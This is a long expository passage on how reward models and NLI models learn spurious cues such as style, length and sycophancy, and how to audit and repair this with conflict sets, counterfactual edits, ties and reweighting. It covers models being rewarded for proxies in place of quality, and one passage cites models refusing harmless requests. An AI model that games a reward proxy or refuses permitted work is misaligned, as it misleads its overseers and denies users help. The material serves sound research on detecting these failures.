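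Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance more directly. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model got right, and rewrote the context to change the correct label without changing the other sentence. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one set in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

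Researchers edited 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task. A standard model trained on the original data got most of the edited examples right. Its accuracy was 75–76% on the related task and varied with the type of edit on SNLI.

| Original label | New label: implied | New label: neither | New label: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neither | 42% | – | 78% |
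| Contradicted | 90% | 78% | – |

The model had clearly learned to use the premise, even though a classifier could guess 70% of the labels without it. But the paper's title overstates this. Average accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, and the model got most examples of one type of edit wrong. The difficulty of the edits may explain some of that gap, but Srikanth and Rudinger themselves attribute a cluster of confident mistakes to strong artifacts.

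Whether a model uses a cue also depends on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface patterns that predicted labels in MultiNLI, then removed the patterns from individual examples while trying to keep the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's on six. Neither model depended on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, one of the strongest associations in the data. A dataset audit can identify cues to worry about, but showing what a model has learned requires testing that model.

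### Relabelling a random sample

To find out how many labels are wrong, someone has to check answers against the leaflets, because no partial-input test can show this. The builder draws 200 of the 10,000 pairs at random and asks a nurse to decide which answer the leaflet supports better. The nurse should not see the original label or know which model wrote which answer, and should be able to call a tie. If some labels came from a rule and others from clicks, each group needs its own sample, since an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one source.

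Suppose a style-only classifier predicts 78% of the labels on held-out pairs, and the nurse, who calls no ties, finds that 30 of the 200 labels are wrong. The error rate is 15%, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5 percentage points either way. The full dataset therefore probably contains between 1,000 and 2,000 wrong labels. Halving the margin would take about 800 pairs.

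The nurse's own mistakes also affect the measured error rate. If she picks the wrong answer at random in 4% of pairs, the true error rate is closer to 12%. Having a second nurse independently relabel the same pairs would show roughly how common such mistakes are.

A reward model could match 78% of the labels by following style, without reading a leaflet. As the personalized answers showed, this does not mean that any of the labels are wrong. Whether training would favour style still depends on how well the model can assess support. If its errors in doing so are independent of the labelling errors, following support matches more labels than following style only when the model assesses support correctly in more than 90% of pairs.

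The two percentages also don't show whether style explains the errors. The builder can find out by running the style classifier on the 200 relabelled pairs, which must be kept out of the classifier's training data. If it again matches 78% of the labels, or 156, the wrong labels could still be divided in very different ways between those 156 and the other 44.

| Wrong labels that match style | Pairs where style and support conflict | Labels wrong in those pairs | Labels wrong in all other pairs |
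|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| 23 of 30 | 60 | 38% | 5% |
| 30 of 30 | 74 | 41% | 0% |

In the top row, the errors are equally common whether or not style conflicts with support, so they behave like random noise. In the bottom row, every error favours the answer with the right style. Training on the bottom-row dataset would push a model towards the proxy much harder, although the error rate and the classifier's accuracy are the same in both rows. Even a sample of 200 is enough to tell these two cases apart, but only for the features in the classifier. Errors that follow some other feature would still look random.

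### Collecting the conflict set

The relabelled sample also supplies the first conflict pairs. The middle row has 60, enough to measure a reward model's accuracy on them to within about 13 percentage points. To find more, the builder can have the nurse check pairs where the classifier is confident. This is efficient, but the builder must leave the extra pairs out of the error rate estimate because they are not a random sample.

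When the labels are reliable, an auditor can skip the nurse and collect the pairs whose label contradicts the style classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava use a group like this to screen for reliance on a pattern, taking examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually predicts. In the middle row, however, 7 of the 44 labels that contradict style are wrong. This method would also miss the 23 conflict pairs whose wrong labels agree with style, which are the pairs that train a model to follow the proxy.

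When a dataset has few examples in which the proxy and the intended property conflict, the builder can write some. Namjoo and colleagues used a language model to write 131 new questions in which the false answer has the negations, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's correct answers, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. The researchers trained simple classifiers on internal representations from nine existing models, using either all of TruthfulQA or the pruned version. For some of these classifiers, the table gives the percentage of new pairs in which the classifier ranked the true answer above the false one.

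| Source of the representations | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 |

Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the conflict set after pruning. On a second set of 131 questions with naturally written answers, pruning made no significant difference to any of them, so an ordinary test would not have shown the benefit. The Llama classifier still did worse than chance on the conflict set after pruning, which suggests that it still relied on style. The conflict pairs are deliberately extreme, so the scores on them are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in normal use.

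Examples written to make the proxy conflict with the intended property can introduce new clues to the correct answer, for example if every true answer sounds unusually blunt. The builder can avoid this by changing the leaflet instead of the answers, much as Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise. One copy of the leaflet gives two days for a wound without stitches, and an edited copy gives seven. The builder pairs each copy with the same two answers, "two days" and "seven days", so only the correct choice changes. A reward model that doesn't use the leaflet will rank the answers the same way both times and get exactly one of the two pairs right.

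## Auditing a trained reward model

Suppose the clinic's builder trains a reward model on the 10,000 pairs. The builder has to examine the model's scores to find out whether they depend on an answer's style or on whether it matches the leaflets.

### Editing one feature and scoring again

The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs. The builder takes the answer "Keep the dressing on for two days", adds "our leaflet advises", and scores both versions. If the score rises and nothing else has changed, the added phrase caused the rise.

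In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions twice, once with more of the feature and once with less. Three people then judged each pair. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public preference dataset.

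For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the human judges prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. High skew is not a fault if people share the preference. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and miscalibration was only about 15%. For length, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%. People in other studies often preferred longer answers, so they may like what the extra words usually contain more than the length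 itself.

Miscalibration should also be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people preferred it 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reported miscalibration is just over 50%, so the models agreed with people about jargon no more often than expected by chance. Even the low figure for structure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since two independent judges who both chose structure 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

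Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choice between the two versions. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model moderately preferred the one with more (+0.36). The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and overlooks their opposite signs.

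Both averages come from the edited pairs, so they do not show what the training labels rewarded. The researchers also examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The models could have learned both preferences from these imbalances. For length and vagueness, however, the response with more of the feature was chosen about as often in the training labels as it was by people judging the edited pairs, so a simple imbalance does not explain why the models favoured these features more than people did.

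Language models acting as judges were also biased, preferring the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Whether an edit changes only one feature

GPT-4o may polish whatever it rewrites, so comparing an original answer with a rewritten one would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of the polish. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had it rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewrites, so that any polish they share cancels out.

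Other changes do not cancel out. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise also has more jargon and more detail, such as a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. The instruction for vagueness is to cover more topics and say less about each, which deliberately changes the content. The published instruction for removing structure is actually to remove agreeable language, which is probably a copying error.

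The human judgments are also uncertain. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, excluding pairs without a majority. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such majorities. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, but the three judges for those pairs were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

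The clinic's builder can avoid some of these problems by writing the edits by hand and asking a nurse to confirm that the leaflet supports both versions equally well. The builder can also reword some answers without changing the feature, for comparison. If this rewording moves the score by 0.4 on average, a change of 0.3 after adding "our leaflet advises" is weak evidence that the phrase itself affects the score.

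The builder should record the size of each change as well as its direction, because skew counts a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 5 equally. Even a small lead can matter, since tuning may amplify it.

### Leaving pairs out of training

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, started from the training pairs instead of a list of features, and asked which pairs a reward model gets right only if it has seen them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of pair $i$. The pair's counterfactual memorization is

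$$\text{CM}_i = E[p_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}] - E[p_i \mid i \text{ held out}],$$

where each average covers several models trained on different subsets. Suppose a nurse prefers a four-word answer to a long one, and the clinic's reward model gives her label a probability of 0.85 after training on the pair but 0.25 without it. The memorization is 0.60. The low second figure shows that what the model learned from other pairs points the wrong way here.

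Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was left out of five subsets. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices. The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from the same 1,396 people whose ratings Chen and colleagues analysed. The second, Community Alignment, supplied 137,000 pairs in which one Llama model wrote all the responses.

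The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from features of the two responses and information about the user. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. In PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the responses contributed most on average (0.45), followed by the strength of the user's preference (0.25) and length and complexity (0.20).

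The reward model wasn't given the names of the 21 models, but it could detect patterns in the text that were typical of each one. It gave high scores to responses from models that users generally liked. When a user rejected a response from one of these models, the reward model often misjudged the pair unless that pair was in its training data. It had apparently learned which models' responses users usually prefer and memorized the exceptions.

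Which factor is strongest depends on the measure, though. On its own, model identity explained only 2% of the variation in memorization, while the strength of the user's preference explained 21%. Preference strength may have mattered more in PRISM because the training loss used it directly, but it also ranked first in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use it.

Every response in Community Alignment had the same source, so model identity could not matter. Information about the user ranked second instead, mainly because the reward models did badly on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these participants' English or topics, and suspect that the reward models memorized something about how the dataset was collected.

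### What regression cannot show about cause

The model-identity result has at least two explanations. The reward model may reward the style of popular models, or it may reward good answers, which popular models write more often. None of the 84 annotated features records whether an answer is correct. If the reward model responds to correctness, the regression can only show this through features correlated with correctness, likely including the name of the source model.

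To separate the effect of style from that of factual content, an auditor could rewrite an unpopular model's answer in a popular model's style, keep the facts the same and see whether the score rises. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes.

They also estimated each held-out probability from only five runs. They deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave better accuracy on new pairs (65% against 63% on PRISM). The models may therefore have memorized more than a well-tuned reward model would. The groups of features ranked almost identically in a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model.

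### Regressing the scores themselves

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to the scores directly. GPT-4 marked each response in HH-RLHF, the crowd-labelled dialogue set, for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. The researchers then fitted

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_f \beta_f\, z_f(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $z_f(y)$ is 1 if the response has feature $f$ and 0 if it does not. The constant $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt share. They call $\beta_f$ the feature imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

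One audit compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, and the imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The second model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so a difference of two points is substantial. The comparison suggests that training on HH-RLHF made the model reward harmlessness, as the dataset's creators intended, and rely less on eloquence.

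An imprint can still attribute an effect to the wrong feature. If eloquent answers are also more accurate and accuracy is not on the list of features, the imprint will attribute accuracy's effect to eloquence. Revel and colleagues ran a partial check by having another model rewrite a random 1% of the dataset in a different tone. After the rewrite, the second reward model matched the human ordering on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Changes in how positive the text sounded made misordering significantly more likely, whereas changes in eloquence had no significant effect. The check recorded only whether a pair's order flipped, so it could have missed a moderate effect on the scores.

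The feature labels are another weakness, since some changed when a different language model assigned them. Some human labels may also be wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ordered correctly, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong, counting only pairs on which GPT-4 had a preference. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore be labeling errors, although GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a bias.

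### Finding features that nobody listed

Researchers can also generate candidate features automatically. Verhoeven and colleagues tried a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input as a combination of a few active features. Here the input was the difference between a language model's internal representations of the two responses. The autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair. GPT-5 described each feature based on pairs that strongly activated it.

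In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs tended to have very short chosen responses, some only a single word. This is consistent with a reward model that favors longer answers. However, Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues reported, and many of their own features had nearly identical descriptions. The descriptions they kept also varied in accuracy, with correlations to their features ranging from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even an accurate description only describes how the responses differ, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the reward model uses that difference.

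*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the responses. A language model, the explainer, reads two scored responses and proposes a behaviour that raised the higher score, for example "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A second model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues then trained the explainer with DPO on preference pairs of passing and failing explanations.

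After this training, 38–48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time. If edits moved scores up or down at random, up to a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. The trained explainer does better than that, but more than half of its plausible-sounding explanations still fail, so each one needs testing before anyone relies on it.

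Even when an edit changes the score as predicted, the proposed explanation may not be the cause. For one question in the paper, about why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation is that answering directly before giving context raises the score. The lower-scoring response says that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, and then that they cannot fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its score by 2.7, but this also gave a muddled response a clear, correct answer. The edit to the better response, which lowered its score by 1.3, is a cleaner test because it only moved the correct answer from the beginning to the end.

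Two language models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended behaviour, so high ratings evidently do not rule out such problems.

He and colleagues used the explainer on 50 response pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found six suspicious preferences: for padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's own details, added neighbouring topics, firmer wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. In their example of the last, an answer gains "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports. An auditor with a fixed list of biases might well have missed that. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) instead has a language model repeatedly propose possible biases and test them.

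### Whether the score depends on the prompt

A reward model that never used the prompt could still do well on many preference pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) checked for this in *Poolwise* by scoring each response with its own prompt and again with four prompts drawn at random from the rest of the dataset.

Pairing responses with the wrong prompts lowered their scores sharply. For four reward models with about 8 billion parameters, the average drop was between 3.2 and 3.7 standard deviations of the original scores, and 98–99% of responses scored higher with the correct prompt than with any of four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. For a fifth, the Tulu 3 reward model, the drop was only 1.1 standard deviations, and 88% of responses scored highest with the correct prompt. When the researchers replaced every response with the same polite, empty reply, the original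 prompt scored highest about as often as expected by chance, so the result was not due to some prompts receiving higher scores whatever the response.

An auditor has to reproduce the input format exactly. Omitting the end-of-text marker shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use one.

A model can also pass this test easily by checking only whether an answer is about dressings, because it would reject that answer under a question about appointments. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also tried related prompts that asked for something different. The drop was smaller for all five models, though only slightly for Tulu 3. The clinic needs an even narrower test that keeps the question and changes only the number of days in the leaflet.

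Their other test uses a sibling response, meaning another answer to the same prompt. They fitted

$$s = a + b_1 h + b_2 h' + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is a response's standardized score, $h$ its human rating and $h'$ the rating of its sibling. A positive $b_2$ means that, among responses with equal ratings, those with better-rated siblings score higher. It was positive for every model on data where some prompts attract better answers than others.

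A positive $b_2$ might mean that the models reward answers for belonging to an easy question, but it could also arise because human ratings are noisy. If a rater gives a good answer a low rating by mistake, a high rating for another answer to the same prompt is some evidence that the first answer deserved a higher rating. Even a model that measured quality perfectly could therefore have a positive $b_2$. The test detects information shared across a prompt's answers, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information wrongly.

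The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so training does not control the part of the score shared by all answers to the same prompt. This shared part does no harm when the builder compares two answers to one question, but it matters if the clinic wants to flag every answer below a fixed score. In one test, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in half of one dataset kept 46–60% of responses in another dataset for five of six reward models. Subtracting each prompt's average score is not a safe fix. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this and then selected the top 30% of responses across prompts, the selected responses had lower helpfulness ratings for all six models.

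### Scoring a model on the conflict set

These methods suggest what a reward model uses, but the builder also needs to know how often it prefers the wrong answer as a result. The builder can measure this on the 200 pairs that the nurse relabelled, provided they were kept out of training. Suppose style and support favour different answers in 60 of those pairs and the same answer in the other 140. The table gives scores for three imaginary reward models. The last column is calculated on the assumption that, within each group of pairs, a model's mistakes are independent of the errors in the original labels.

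| Reward model | Correct when style and support agree (140 pairs) | Correct on the conflict set (60 pairs) | Correct overall | Matches the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows style | 133 (95%) | 18 (30%) | 75.5% | about 77% |
| Mostly follows the leaflet | 112 (80%) | 45 (75%) | 78.5% | about 71% |
| Weak at both | 84 (60%) | 33 (55%) | 58.5% | about 57% |

The first model would score higher on an ordinary test using held-out pairs with the original labels. The second scores three points higher overall against the nurse's labels, but a sample of 200 is too small to establish that difference. The gap is clear on the conflict set, where the first model scores 30% and the second 75%, each with a margin of error of about 12 points or less.

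The builder should compare the second column with the first. The third model does poorly on the conflict set, but almost as poorly elsewhere, so its main problem is weak judgment. The first model's accuracy drops by 65 points, and on the conflict set it picks the answer with the favoured style 70% of the time. Conflict pairs may be harder, which could explain part of the drop, but difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, not well below it.

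In each pair of leaflets, one copy gives two days and the other seven. A reward model that ignores the leaflet ranks the answers the same way for both copies, so it is right half the time, the same as random guessing. The builder should therefore count a success only when the model ranks the answers correctly for both copies. A model that guesses independently each time then scores 25%, and one that ignores the leaflet scores zero.

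## Repairs and what they leave unfixed

A repair can change the pairs, each pair's weight in training, or the training objective. Whether a repair can work depends on how the labels relate to both the proxy and the intended criterion. The clinic's first 1,000 pairs, which the builder labelled with the leaflet rule, fall into four cells.

| | Label favours the supported answer | Label favours the unsupported answer |
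|---|---|---|
| Label favours the leaflet-sounding answer | A: 882 | B: 98 |
| Label favours the plainer answer | C: 18 | D: 2 |

A reward model that follows support matches the labels in A and C, and one that follows the trace matches those in A and B. Support therefore fits the labels better only if C is larger than B, but here B is more than five times as large as C. If every label were correct, B and D would be empty, and the trace would only correlate with correct labels, which is a milder problem.

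### Changing the pairs

Relabelling by the criterion is the most direct repair. When a nurse corrects a label in B, the pair moves to C, because the plainer answer is now chosen. If she checks pairs in random order, C outnumbers B after about 410 of the 1,000. Once she has checked them all, the leaflet-sounding answer is still better in 884 pairs, so a reward model that reads leaflets poorly may still rely on the trace.

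The builder can weaken that correlation by drawing both answers from the same source, which here means giving the model the leaflet both times. The presence of the leaflet then can't predict the label, so somebody has to compare the answers to assign one. Fewer pairs will also contain one correct and one incorrect answer. If the model is right 90% of the time with the leaflet and its errors are independent, 18% of pairs will, down from 42% in the earlier example, where only one answer had the leaflet. Length and tone still vary between the answers.

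The best evidence for same-source pairs comes from the safety comparison in *More is Less*, where they led to the fewest of the worst failures, although the labelling method changed along with the source.

The builder can also add counterfactual pairs to the existing data. For one kind of pair, the builder takes a leaflet-sounding answer that correctly gives two days, changes the figure to seven, and marks the original as chosen. Both versions have the same trace, so only support can explain the label. The builder can also pair a plain, supported answer with a leaflet-sounding, unsupported one, which adds a pair to C. With 81 such pairs, C would outweigh B. These additions help even when the old labels were based on the proxy, because the new labels are based on the criterion. However, they counteract only the features that the builder thought to vary, and careless editing can introduce a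 new trace.

### Adding ties

A tie is a pair of responses that are equal on the criterion but differ in the proxy. Moya and colleagues, whose theory of two channels explains how spurious features gain weight, propose adding ties to the training data with a randomly chosen label. The loss function stays the same. If the model gives one of the tied responses a lead of $m$, its average loss over the two possible labels is

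$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the lead is zero. The reward model fitted earlier to the builder's labels gives the leaflet-sounding answer a lead of 3.89, so its loss would be 1.97 on every tie. It can reduce that loss only by relying less on the trace, since the tied answers do not differ in support.

Suppose the nurse finds 300 pairs in which the leaflet supports both answers equally well but one sounds more like a leaflet. Adding them to the builder's 1,000 pairs lowers the best-fitting lead for the trace from 3.89 to 1.37 and the lead for support from 2.20 to 1.52. Support then narrowly outweighs the trace, even though all 100 wrong labels remain. So ties can help when the proxy set the labels, as long as someone uses the criterion to identify the ties.

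Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task described earlier, in which details such as lobby size predict the better hotel during training. They added ties between hotels of nearly equal value, amounting to 30% of the original data. The table gives the percentage of test choices the model got right.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
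| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so extra data cannot explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. The model still did best when the correlation held, which suggests it still relied somewhat on the details. In the experiment with a small neural network, once the training set had 32,000 pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%.

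Ties also reduce reliance on features that nobody has named, provided the tied responses differ in them. But real ties are hard to find. If a judge mistakenly rates a polished answer with the wrong number of days as equal to a plain, correct one, random labels on that pair teach the model to ignore the error.

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, then picked the ties whose two responses it scored furthest apart. They made the ties by editing the preferred response. In a hotel task, they replaced seven irrelevant details in the better hotel's profile, and in a safety task, they removed emojis they had added to the safe response.

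With 500 ties chosen this way, a 1-billion-parameter model got 92.1% of hotel choices right when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. A method that needs more computation, because it estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on the irrelevant features, did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

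In these experiments, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. The clinic would lack this advantage. In natural data, a large lead may reflect a real difference in quality, so selecting for large leads could favour pairs that someone had wrongly called ties. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

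### The limit of reweighting

Reweighting keeps the existing pairs and labels but counts some pairs more than others. A builder who can detect the trace could give extra weight to the 20 pairs in C and D, whose labels contradict it. If each of them counts more than 5.4 times as much as any other pair, C outweighs B. If each counts 49 times as much, the trace no longer predicts the label at all, while support still matches 90% of the weighted labels. But those 20 pairs then carry half of the total weight, and by a standard formula the dataset is equivalent to only about 78 equally weighted pairs.

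No positive weight can fill an empty cell. If the trace decided every label, C and D would be empty, with 900 pairs in A and 100 in B. The most that reweighting could do is remove B. In the remaining pairs, the supported answer is always the leaflet-sounding one, so a reward model that follows support and one that follows the trace give every pair the same lead. Their losses are equal whatever weights the builder chooses:

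$$-\sum_{i \in A} w_i \log \sigma(m_i^{\text{support}}) = -\sum_{i \in A} w_i \log \sigma(m_i^{\text{trace}}), \qquad \text{because } m_i^{\text{support}} = m_i^{\text{trace}}.$$

The same holds for any other objective that depends only on the labels and the leads. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however much data there is. A builder can still add a penalty for the trace, but must already know that the trace is the feature to avoid. Without such help, the rule a model learns depends on other things, such as ease of learning, which usually favours the trace.

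### Weights from surface edits

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights by testing the reward model as it trains. For each pair, it uses simple rules to strip surface features, such as formatting and stock phrases, from the chosen response while trying to keep its content. It then measures how much the chosen response's lead changes, and adds a penalty if the rejected response now scores higher. The result is a sensitivity score $s$, and the pair gets the weight $\max(0.1,\, 1-s)$. For example, if removing "our leaflet advises" cut the lead from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair would get a weight of 0.5.

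In the clinic's data, this would mainly affect A and B, where the chosen answer sounds like the leaflet. If every pair in those cells fell to the minimum weight and the rest kept full weight, B would count as 9.8 pairs and C as 18, so support would fit the data better than the proxy. The method could correct for labels that followed the proxy, but only if its rules detect the trace and C is not empty.

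Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses written in various styles. The longer or more heavily formatted response is correct in Easy items and incorrect in Hard items, while the styles match in Normal items. A 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard items and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal items, but hardly changed on Easy items. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% on Hard items. The gain on Normal items suggests that the smaller model also became better at judging content, but its 50% accuracy on Hard items is no better than guessing.

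When the researchers computed the sensitivity scores once, before training, the smaller model got only 38.5% of Hard items right, worse than with no reweighting. They suggest the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the scores were meant to detect. The method edits only chosen responses, so it can miss cues in rejected ones, and some edits may remove useful content.

### Weights from a benchmark

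In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) directly estimated the effect of each training pair on RM-Bench. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions with a lower loss on a given training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard items, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The estimated size of this effect is the pair's susceptibility. They then solved for the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, and retrained the model with the new weights.

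About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers reversed the label and used the weight's absolute value. Reversing the label lets this method move a pair from B to C, which positive weights cannot do. The method can also use information missing from the training labels, because RM-Bench has its own correct labels and its Hard items are a conflict set for style. The clinic would need a similar set of pairs checked against its leaflets.

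The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained without reweighting. The second row uses separate targets for each of RM-Bench's five subject categories. The third row is a simpler baseline that sets weights by length alone, giving longer chosen responses less weight.

| Reweighting | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility, one target per difficulty | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
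| Susceptibility, targets by subject and difficulty | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

In the first row, the gain on Hard items and the loss on Easy ones almost cancel. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it got no better at choosing between responses in matching styles. The length-only weights overcorrected and made the model prefer the plainer response, with 72.0% accuracy on Hard items and 46.3% on Easy ones. That baseline comes from a single run, and the researchers matched its strength to their own method instead of tuning it. Weaker weights might have done better, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement depends on susceptibilities.

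The first target also caused a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound suspicious, where the correct response answers and the incorrect one refuses. On the Easy items of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was rightly preferred to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs a low average weight and reversed 27% of their labels. Restoring their normal weight cut the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the overall gain on Hard items.

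Susceptibilities also give some evidence about the repairs that change the pairs. The training data includes OffsetBias, a set of pairs that other researchers built to counter stylistic bias. In four of the five subject categories, giving these pairs more weight was predicted to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, as a debiasing set should. The data also includes Magpie Ultra, which pairs chosen responses from an instruction-tuned model with rejected ones from a base model. These pairs mostly helped with Easy items, as expected if they teach a model to recognize which model wrote a response.

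The researchers used RM-Bench as both target and test, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 chips. The resulting weights can be reused within a model family, where they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. For a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

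### When one bias replaces another

Developers can also change the objective, for instance by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. If the clinic's builder penalizes "our leaflet advises" heavily enough, relying on the phrase no longer improves the reward model's results on the objective. But suppose that exact figures copied from the leaflet match 940 of the 1,000 labels, while support matches only 900. With the phrase penalized, the model would then fit the labels better by following the figures than by following support.

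Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that unwanted features tend to correlate with quality and with one another, so if developers remove one from the reward, the tuned model can still exploit the others. Developers may not notice, because they usually test a repair on a fixed set of responses rather than on new ones the tuned model writes.

A simple version of their mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. Assume that the three are normally distributed in the reference model's responses, and let $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ be the covariances of length with confidence and with quality. If the developer removes length from the reward, the averages after tuning change by

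$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{c_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{c_{13}}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model's longer responses tend to be less confident but better, for example with covariances $c_{12} = -0.5$ and $c_{13} = 0.5$, then at $\beta = 1$ the repair raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. A benchmark made of other responses cannot detect this, because its scores do not depend on the reference model's covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repair can produce the same benchmark results whether it succeeds, shifts the bias or makes the responses worse, even if the benchmark measures true quality perfectly.

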